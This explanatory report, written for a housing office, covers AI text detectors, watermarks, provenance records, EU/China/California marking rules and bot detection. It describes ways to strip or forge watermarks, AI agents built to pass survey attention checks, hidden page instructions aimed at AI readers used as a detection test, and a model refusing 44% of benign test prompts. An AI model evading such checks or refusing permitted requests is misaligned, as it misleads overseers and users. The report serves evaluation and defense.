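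The organisers of NeurIPS's 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, went further and rejected papers based on results from the AI detector Pangram. Their rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram flagged every block of text in 273 of 969 submissions. As a control, the organisers tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none had half or more of its text flagged. They then switched to blocks of about 100 words so that a few AI sentences would be less likely to get a long passage flagged, accepting that they would miss more AI text.

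They rejected 178 papers, including 77 solely because Pangram had flagged at least 90% of the text. For the other 101, they also considered whether the authors had declared AI use, had submitted several solo papers, or had another rejected paper. The 178 rejections carried no ordinary right of appeal. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could submit a version history showing what they had written before and after using AI.

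By the 3/n rule, the control papers alone can't rule out a false positive rate of up to 1.9%, or about 18 of the 969 papers. The larger independent tests suggest a much lower rate. Even so, an appeal is a small burden compared with a wrongly rejected paper, and the organisers were already prepared to read version histories. ICLR used detectors more cautiously, to pick out papers for examination by its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing.

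### When a person and a machine both wrote it

Many housing letters will mix human and AI work. An applicant may supply the facts and have a chatbot word them, or have it tidy a finished draft. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas 99% of the time and the prose 81% of the time. If it were as accurate on housing letters, separate results for ideas and prose would be more useful to the office than a single AI score.

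Tests disagree on how often detectors flag text that AI has lightly edited. When the NeurIPS organisers had an AI model edit passages from ten old papers, Pangram flagged none of the edits that their rules allowed. It also never flagged a passage that was 20% or less AI-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% of lightly AI-edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram flagged none of the unedited 2013–15 abstracts, so the editing caused its flags on the edited ones from those years.

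Different thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. NeurIPS required a probability above 0.75 for each block, while the threshold for the abstracts was only 0.5. The instructions for a "light" edit may also have differed. Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate. An office that permits light editing should have a model make the permitted kinds of edits to some of its old letters, then count how many the detector flags.

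The "mixed" label needs the same care. In the admissions essays written before ChatGPT, false positives were rare when only confident "AI" labels counted. GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when "mixed" and lower-confidence labels also counted.

### Non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time were biased against non-native English writers. This was probably because many detectors relied on how predictable a text was, and writers with a smaller English vocabulary tend to choose more common words. Current commercial classifiers work differently, so the 2023 error rates no longer apply to them.

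There is little later evidence on this bias. In *Does African Writing Sound Like AI?*, Cremieux ran Pangram on the recoverable articles from the Pan African Review, a journal that had carried a complaint about such bias. Pangram flagged none of those from before language models. But Cremieux openly admires the company, and professional writers, many of whom learned English at school from an early age, are not a good test for people who are still learning it. The large tests of 2025 and 2026 don't report separate error rates for non-native writers. A housing office with many recent immigrants among its applicants should therefore measure the false positive rate on these applicants' old letters separately, because a low average could hide a high rate for this group.

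### Could detection become impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection must get harder as AI writing becomes more like human writing. Their argument uses two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart human and AI writing are. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

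The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. In symbols, D ≤ F + TV, and D can't exceed 1. The AUROC is the area under the curve of D plotted against F, and the area under this limit is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector could catch at most 21% of AI letters.

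The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would lower it, and supported this with toy data and GPT-2 models from 2019, where TV fell as the models grew. The 2026 tests suggest that TV remains high for ordinary AI text, since a detection rate of 97% with a false positive rate of 0.01% is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. One plausible reason is that companies train chatbots to give answers that users like, which isn't the same as imitating how people write. TV could still be much smaller for a model instructed to imitate one person. A watermark raises TV by deliberately making AI text differ from human text.

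Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the bound applies to a single sample, and that small differences add up over many. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts, which gives a TV of 0.2 if nothing else differs. With 25 independent texts, all from the same source, the TV between collections of AI and human texts rises to about 0.69 and the bound on the AUROC to 0.95. With 101 texts, the bound is above 0.99. As the number of texts grows, the collection's TV approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single text, so halving that value roughly quadruples the number of texts needed.

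This reply helps a platform with hundreds of posts from one account more than an office with one letter from each applicant. A longer letter contains more evidence, but its sentences aren't independent. The 25 texts also have to share a source, but an applicant may write one letter and have a chatbot write the next. If no difference remained between human and AI writing, more text wouldn't help.

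### False accusations

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York judge annulled Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student, Orion Newby, had used AI to write an essay. The detector Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied the charge, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI at 0%. The university upheld the accusation and required him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor who had reported Newby later wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and advised Newby to tell the office that the essay "was not written with AI".

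Marber held that this email undermined the accusation. The university had also ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser, and let the official who issued the finding handle the appeal. The judge ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The ruling shows that the university had no sound basis for its finding, but it doesn't prove that Turnitin was wrong. The judge didn't test the software's accuracy or establish who wrote the essay, and the two scores of 0% prove little without those detectors' miss rates.

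Proving that a detector has mistaken human writing for AI usually requires a text too old for AI to have written, such as Shane's book. Pangram's chief executive offered a bounty for such errors, and InsideHook's *A Case Against Pangram, the AI Detection Software That Works* reports that the only one found so far is a 2005 poem by Tao Lin that repeats one phrase over 4,000 times. That is encouraging for Pangram, but most people who write something new have no such proof. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that she had written a sample herself and believed she lost a larger job because of detector results, though the client denied that they were the deciding factor. She now avoids some words and leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look human.

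The consequences of a flag should therefore be easy to reverse. At the housing office, an officer could respond to a flag by checking the facts in the letter, as with any doubtful application, without accusing the applicant or delaying the case. If authorship itself mattered, the office could run a second detector and then ask experienced readers. A panel of five would cost $1,890 for all 189 flagged letters. The applicant should see the result and the reasons for it, and be able to show drafts or explain how they wrote the letter. Someone other than the officer who raised the suspicion should decide any appeal.

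## Watermarks, signed records and labels on AI content

Detectors such as Pangram rely on unintended differences between human and AI writing. AI companies can instead mark content when their systems make it, by putting a watermark into the words or pixels, attaching a signed provenance record to the file, or adding a label that people can read. With a well-designed watermark, the tester can calculate the false positive rate in advance instead of estimating it from old letters, but the test only works on output that carries the watermark.

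### The green-list watermark

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 200 tokens make 150 English words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark that influences the choice of each token:

1. The software uses the previous token, combined with a secret key, to start a random number generator.
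2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. The model picks its next token using the adjusted scores.

With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word had a 99% probability because almost nothing else would fit, its probability falls only to 93%. The watermark therefore does little damage where the right word is obvious, but those words also provide little evidence that the text is watermarked.

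The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists for each position in the text and counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists should land on green with probability γ each time, so the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the excess of green tokens over chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text.

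Suppose γ is 0.5 and a letter has 140 green tokens out of 200. An unmarked letter of that length would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 40 / 7.07 = 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked letters would score this high. A note with 35 green tokens out of 50 has the same green share, 70%, but z is only 10 / 3.54 = 2.8. About three in 1,000 unmarked notes would score that high.

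Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z > 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. If the housing office's 10,000 letters were all human, it could expect 0.3 wrong flags. To catch the 50-token note, the office would have to lower the threshold to 2.8, which would wrongly flag about 30 people. At a green share of 70%, z equals 0.4 × √T, so a text needs just over 100 tokens to pass the threshold of 4. Halving the excess over chance quadruples the length required, so at a green share of 60% a text needs just over 400 tokens.

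Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on 200-token passages from a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, often ones in which the model recited training data. Repetition can also make the detector flag human writing. If a person keeps using a phrase whose second word is green, each use raises the count, so the detector should count a repeated phrase only once. Housing letters full of stock phrases would need this precaution.

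### How SynthID-Text differs

Green lists change how likely each word is. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can leave those probabilities unchanged and alter only the source of randomness used to choose each word. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and gives each a pseudorandom value calculated from the key and the preceding tokens (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). The candidates then compete in a tournament, where the one with the higher value advances. The system generally uses the preceding four tokens and several rounds, according to *Watermarking* (2026).

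Suppose a round has two candidates and the model considers "flat" and "home" equally likely. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and the values make no difference. The other half, the word with the higher value wins, so it is chosen 75% of the time overall. The values change in the next sentence and may favour the other word, so each word still appears half the time when averaged over many contexts. But someone with the key can see that the chosen words had unusually high values, which the detector measures by averaging the values of all the tokens in the text.

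This guarantee applies to one response at a time. With a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger configuration that alters the probabilities, much as a green list does.

Google's live test covered nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes how Google served a watermarked model to some users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with everyone else's. There was no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that users didn't notice a loss of quality, but the ratings don't measure how often the detector was right. Google also ran the test itself and published only aggregate results.

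Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark changed the measured quality no more than a different random seed did. On code, the share of problems solved fell by 3.1 percentage points for one model and did not fall for the other. Detection was much weaker than in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, even though the threshold allowed far more false positives.

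| Watermark | Tested by | False positive rate | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 0.003% | 98.4% | Not tested |
| SynthID-Text | Nemecek and colleagues | 1% | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | 1% | about 80% | about 95% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models and texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used an older model that continued news articles. Nemecek and colleagues used chatbots, whose word choices are probably more predictable, and a simpler detector than the best one available for SynthID-Text. That detector did little better than chance on code.

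The last row shows OpenAI's watermark, announced in October 2026. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* explains that its developers limit how much of the model's unpredictability the watermark may use. The figures in that row are for subjects such as psychology. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that OpenAI found much lower detection rates for mathematics, and that changing a tenth of the words in a 400-token passage cut detection from about 92% to 66%. An applicant revising a chatbot's draft could easily change that many words.

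### Who can check a text

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude models released since August 2026 and has been adding it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the watermarking applies worldwide. OpenAI chose to introduce textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU, but developers elsewhere can switch it on for some models.

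Each company has its own key, and there is no shared detector. The housing office would have to query every provider to check one letter properly, and it may not currently have access to any of their detectors. Anthropic offers text detection to eligible organisations such as regulators, the police, media, researchers and schools. OpenAI considers requests from researchers and expert organisations case by case.

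Someone without the key can't reliably tell whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) repeatedly asked Claude models to copy a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should tilt the choice of fruit differently for different numbers. An established version of this test found no such tilt in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned version did find a tilt in Fable, and found none in two models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and its refusals depended partly on the number, so the result was inconclusive under rules set beforehand. An open model without a watermark showed a tilt of the same size.

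Anthropic's assurance that the watermark can't identify a user is equally hard to check. The published method contains no user information, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and see which one matches a text. Only an audit of the company's keys could rule this out.

Access to a detector wouldn't settle every case either. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested one open-source set-up of SynthID-Text as possible court evidence. The set-up wrongly flagged 5.4% of human texts, including a standard typing-test sentence, and returned "uncertain" in 80% of cases. These rates don't describe Google's or Anthropic's private detectors, for which neither company has published calibration data.

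### Signed records for files

Images, recordings and documents can carry a signed record as well as a watermark. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies call them Content Credentials. Camera makers use them too, so a record can support the claim that a photograph came from a camera.

The program that makes the file computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. It puts the hash into a record with statements about the file's origin, such as which program made it. It signs this record with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner. A checking program computes the hash again from the file it received. If the two hashes differ, the file changed after signing. The checker also tests the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the certificate comes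 from an authority it trusts. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed record and keep the earlier one, which gives the file a history.

A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the record's statements are true. If a tenant sends a photograph of mould with a valid camera record, the housing office knows which kind of device signed it, but not whose wall it shows.

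The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI lists uploading, downloading, editing, converting and sharing a file among the ways its metadata can disappear, and a screenshot never contains it. Platforms don't always pass the information on to viewers, either. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test used only one video and predates the EU's marking rules. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, but calculating the share of AI videos it labels would also require knowing how many it missed.

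A watermark in an image's pixels can survive some changes that remove its signed record, so OpenAI includes both in its images, with Google's SynthID as the watermark. Anthropic announced only the signed record for images. Tom's Hardware's *Claude will begin digitally watermarking marking AI-generated text and images* points out that a copied picture becomes untraceable without a pixel watermark.

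### What the law requires in December 2026

Marking is now a legal duty in several places. The table gives the main rules in the EU, China and California.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark output so that software can identify it as AI-made | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
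| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals that use such systems | Label deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, online platforms and users who post | Add visible labels and hidden metadata; check and display them; declare AI content | 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio; offer a visible one; provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
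| | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users include provenance data in what they record | 1 January 2028 |

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) traces the EU's December date to the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. The regulation gave extra time only for machine-readable marking by systems already on sale. Article 50 separately requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

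Both EU duties have exceptions. A provider doesn't have to mark the output of standard editing tools, or changes that don't substantially alter the user's input. Text on public matters needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but Hamit reports that checking spelling and formatting doesn't count as review. Purely personal use is exempt. The labelling duty for text wouldn't apply to a refusal sent to one housing applicant, even if AI wrote all of it, because the refusal isn't published to inform the public. The company that supplies the office's AI system would still have to mark the output.

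A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code doesn't require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens. Neither the law nor the code sets a minimum detection rate, so it is unclear whether a watermark that a detector finds in 39% of passages would satisfy the law.

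China's measures make platforms responsible for more of the labeling. A platform that finds the hidden metadata must label the post as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the post "possibly" AI-generated, and if it only detects signs of AI, it uses "suspected". The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter or forge the labels. California's law doesn't cover text, and an October 2025 amendment set its current dates. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States has no federal watermarking requirement.

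### What a found or missing mark tells the office

A valid mark is strong evidence of origin, but a missing mark is almost no evidence either way. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a check of 400 images from when OpenAI was introducing SynthID for images. Half of the images came from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The check found the watermark in 36 of those 200 and in none of the others.

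If an image has an even chance of being AI-made before the check, finding a mark raises that chance to at least 92%, while finding none lowers it only to 45%. The 92% figure allows for a false-positive rate of 1.5%, because the true rate could still be that high even with no false positives in 200 images. Detection rates should rise as marking spreads, but a found mark will remain stronger evidence than a missing one wherever much AI content carries no mark that the checker can read.

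For text, the strength of a positive result depends heavily on the detection threshold. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of the housing office's 10,000 letters, and 250 of these came from a service whose watermark the office can test. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the office finds 200 of the marked letters but also flags about 90 human letters and 8 unmarked AI ones. People wrote about 30% of the flagged letters themselves. At the stricter false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the office might find only 150 marked letters, but it would expect 0.3 wrong flags. An office told only that a watermark was found should therefore ask what false positive rate the provider chose.

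At either threshold, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a person wrote the letter. With the looser threshold, it lowers the chance that the letter came from AI only from 10% to 8%.

### Open models and forged marks

Some unmarked content comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software that picks each token adds the watermarks described here, and a person who runs a model on their own computer can change that software. Researchers have trained watermarks into the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can change those too. The EU requires providers of AI systems to mark their output, so a company that builds a public chatbot on an open model must do so. A developer that only publishes the weights doesn't have to, though it may sign the code of practice.

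Someone could also put a false mark on human work, for example to discredit a genuine complaint. Anyone who obtains a green-list key can choose words that pass the test, and researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes learn enough of a watermark's pattern to imitate it. This is one reason companies keep their keys and detectors private. Nemecek and colleagues note that other designs let anyone verify a watermark with a public key without being able to forge one. C2PA signatures already work this way. Producing a valid signature requires the signer's private key, though a person can still feed false material to a legitimate signing program.

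### Human work with an AI mark

A genuine mark can also mislead, because people often give their own writing to an AI system. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that a release they drafted themselves could carry an AI mark after Claude cleaned it up, translated it or formatted it. The strength of the mark depends on how many words the system chose. Anthropic says that proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, while a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. The watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

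At the housing office, this would most affect applicants who know little English. A tenant might write a letter in Arabic about a leaking roof, have Claude translate it, and then send the translation. A detector with Anthropic's key could correctly find the watermark, even though the tenant supplied every fact and decided what to ask for.

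## Separating automated visitors and accounts from people

A person who types a housing letter and an agent that submits one for someone else can send the office the same words, but they usually move through the web form differently. A site can record how the cursor moved, which software loaded the page and how many other forms came from the same connection. If the visitor has an account, the site can also review the account's activity over weeks or months.

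### Puzzles, risk scores and rate limits

The best-known check is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Many of these puzzles are now easier for software than for people. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) cites a 2023 study of 1,400 people in which automated solvers read distorted text with nearly 100% accuracy, while people managed 50% to 84%. Commercial solving services charge at most about $3 per thousand puzzles. CAPTCHAs can still make a large attack slower and more expensive. hCaptcha, a company that sells them, says it regularly sees attacks fall by 70% to 90%, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't show how many real visitors also gave up.

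Puzzles also take up people's time. Cloudflare reported that the average time in a challenge fell from 32 seconds to about one when it replaced puzzles with Turnstile, which mostly runs its checks in the background. At 32 seconds each, the housing office's 10,000 applicants would spend a total of 89 hours on puzzles. Some would never be able to solve them. A blind applicant can't pick out the traffic lights in a photograph, a sound-based alternative doesn't help someone who is also deaf, and a puzzle that relies on memory or quick reading can stop a person with a cognitive disability. An office that uses puzzles needs to offer another way to apply, such as a phone line.

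Risk scoring screens visitors without asking them to solve a puzzle. In Google's reCAPTCHA v3, a script on the page collects signals about the visit and obtains a short-lived token. The site's server sends the token to Google and gets back a score between 0 and 1, with values near 1 meaning the visitor is probably a person. Most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off. Rijo notes that once a site passes the free limit of a million checks a month, Google returns 0.9 for every visitor, so a site that doesn't monitor its usage could stop screening without noticing.

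Some signals describe behaviour, such as typing rhythm, scrolling and cursor movement. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) measures how directly the cursor travels, with a straight line scoring 1. People solving CAPTCHAs averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Simulated bots averaged 0.92 for a simple script and 0.72 for a more sophisticated one. If the scores follow the bell curves that the study assumes, flagging every score above 0.85 would catch 92% of the simple bots but only 14% of the sophisticated ones, and would wrongly flag 2% of people. One signal is rarely enough, so detection systems combine many.

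Behavioural signals create a different problem for disabled visitors. Someone who navigates by keyboard may produce no cursor path, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence without a keystroke. A system designed around mouse movement and typing may classify both as unusual. The benchmarks and surveys discussed below don't include separate error rates for disabled people, so the office should test any system with volunteers who use assistive software before relying on its scores.

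Other signals describe the browser and the network. A browser fingerprint combines details such as the browser version, device type and settings. It can expose software that only pretends to be a browser, but most AI agents use real browsers. *FP-Agent* compared seven agents with people who booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum, and found that fingerprints were of limited use when several agents shared the same browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from people and from each other.

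Visitors also lose some privacy when sites use these signals. Google's score can use any Google cookies in the browser, so a visitor who blocks them gives the system less information. Shivam reports in *Why staying anonymous online could get much harder as AI bots multiply* that Google has also asked people in private browsing mode to sign in to prove they are human.

Rate limits cap how many requests a site accepts from one source in a given time. They help when one source submits many forms, but they usually identify the source by its IP address. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, explains that hundreds or even thousands of people may now share a single address. Slashdot's *ISPs More Likely To Throttle Netizens Who Connect Through Carrier-Grade NAT* adds that blocking and slowing fall more heavily on users in countries that received few addresses. If the housing office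 accepted five forms an hour from each address, the sixth person to apply from a public library within an hour would have to wait.

### Benchmarks that leave out people

Companies that sell these checks also publish tests of them. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared the company's own product, Proof of Human, with reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro. Simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents carried out five tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form or a survey. Each system was tested on 150 sessions, and detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with Roundtable's product the highest. Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, which rely mainly on device and network signals, had the lowest rates. The other three also analyse behaviour, such as overly even typing or overly precise clicks.

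The published rates combine all three kinds of bot, so they don't show how well each system did against AI agents alone. Roundtable also counted hCaptcha as catching a bot whenever a puzzle appeared, unless an AI agent solved it. Many agents declined to attempt the puzzles, but most could solve them easily when they tried, so hCaptcha's true rate may be lower.

More importantly, these detection rates cover only machines. A system that labelled every visitor a bot would score 100%, and Roundtable acknowledges that it didn't measure how often the systems flagged people as bots.

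Resemble AI reported an even larger gap between its own product and competing tools. Rijo (2026) reports in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that Resemble's product flagged at least 98.8% of the agents that six other tools mostly missed. The company did not give a sample size or say how often its product mistook people for agents.

Zhang, Walatka and other university researchers (2026) measured that error rate in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to AI agents and to 211 people who took it in person. reCAPTCHA v3 flagged fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the runs by three commercial agents with simple instructions. Together with four other tests, it caught every run by those agents, but five people (2.4%) also failed at least one test. Because that count is so small, the true rate could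 be as high as about 5%.

Suppose the housing office had checks this good, and agents submitted 1,000 of its 10,000 forms. The checks would flag all 1,000 and also 216 people, so 18% of the flags would be wrong. If agents submitted only 100 of the forms, the checks would flag all 100 and about 238 people, so 70% of the flags would be wrong.

The office can't tell which case it is in from general traffic figures. Rijo's CAPTCHA explainer reports that 57.4% of web page requests across Cloudflare's network were automated in one week of mid-2026, but that figure includes search engines and data collectors, which don't apply for housing. Fortune (2026) points out that such counts also miss agents that browse like people, because the systems recognise only bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern.

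### AI respondents in online surveys

Online surveys pay strangers small sums to fill them in, which makes them an obvious target for bots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini to test whether the usual defences would stop it. One layer read each question and entered the answer, imitating human reading times, typing and mouse movement. The other gave the model an invented person's age, education, income and politics, along with its earlier answers, and prompted it for a reply consistent with them.

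Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times, with a new invented person each time. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks (10 errors in 6,000 trials), which test whether a respondent is reading properly, for example by asking for a particular answer. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as quoting the American Constitution exactly. It did leave some clues, such as naming 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

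The journal PNAS gave Westwood's study a prize, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). PNAS later rejected a critical letter, *Reply to Westwood*, which Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) published themselves. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help with answers, an agent that someone sends to a survey, and an agent that keeps up its own account on a survey panel. They argue that Westwood tested only an agent sent to a survey but drew conclusions about panels, and they object that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but these ties don't make the distinction less valid.

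Panel companies say an account's history is much harder to fake than one set of answers. Prolific's Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, points to device records and months of past participation. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists a mobile number from a paid carrier, a match with public records, a consistent location, and answers that don't change implausibly between surveys. But *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says most research platforms require minimal proof that a participant is human.

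Matching people to public records can backfire, too. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans that kept only those whose name and address matched a voter database. This removed 64% of the sample, mostly genuine people who weren't registered or didn't want to give their details. The share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, a sign of careless or dishonest answering, rose from 7% to 12%. Questions about impossible experiences, such as a visit to the International Space Station, worked better and cut that share to 1%. But these questions mainly catch careless people, and Westwood's agent never claimed an impossible experience.

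Bad survey answers often come from people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated accounts that looked like bots. When shown pictures of everyday objects, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English name, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, and video interviews showed that they were real people. People also get help from AI. In a pilot on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is reason to suspect that they used a chatbot, though not proof.

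Two studies have tried to count the agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers one, funded by the survey platform Prolific. Prolific's software flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. In a trial, the software recognised all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. By the 3/n rule, its false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%. The people in the trial also had good records on the platform. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the software.

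Zhang and colleagues started with 12 tests and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. The most effective test flagged text that was entered too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. The others were a multi-part reverse shibboleth, reCAPTCHA, and two instructions, hidden from view, that told any AI reading the page to give an odd answer. A screen reader might read such an instruction aloud, so a blind respondent could wrongly fail the test. The last column of the table applies the earlier base-rate formula, using a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 2.4%.

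| Platform | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests | Estimated share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

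The estimates are probably too high, because people at home who look up or paste in answers can fail the same tests. Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person group's. MTurk did far worse than the rest in both studies, which suggests that a platform's checks on its members matter a great deal.

Undetected agents could also bias the estimates in the other direction. Experts who didn't know the tests built six agents, which failed every time. An expert who knew the tests built one that passed every time, although it didn't attempt reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so running it for the pay would lose money. Someone who wanted to sway a poll might accept that loss. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses could have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US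 election campaign. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost $324. The attacker would also need 52 accounts that the panel trusted. Zhang and colleagues examined how platforms with low failure rates, such as Prolific, enrol members, and concluded that these procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching large numbers of agents.

### Judging an account by its history

Social platforms can judge accounts in a similar way, by the timing of their activity, their coordination with other accounts and their place in the network. The clearest sign of automation in the timing is activity no person could keep up. *Autoreflection* (2026) gives the example of posts exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But a person can schedule posts in advance, so regular timing shows that posting is automated but not who wrote the posts.

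An investigator can detect coordination only by comparing accounts. On Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, Li found four accounts that had written 32% of all comments. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all their activity fell on a single day. Li concludes that one person probably ran all four. A search for copied text would have missed them, because their comments were more varied than the average account's. Before treating such a pattern as proof, an investigator should check for an innocent trigger, such as a notification that reaches many users at once.

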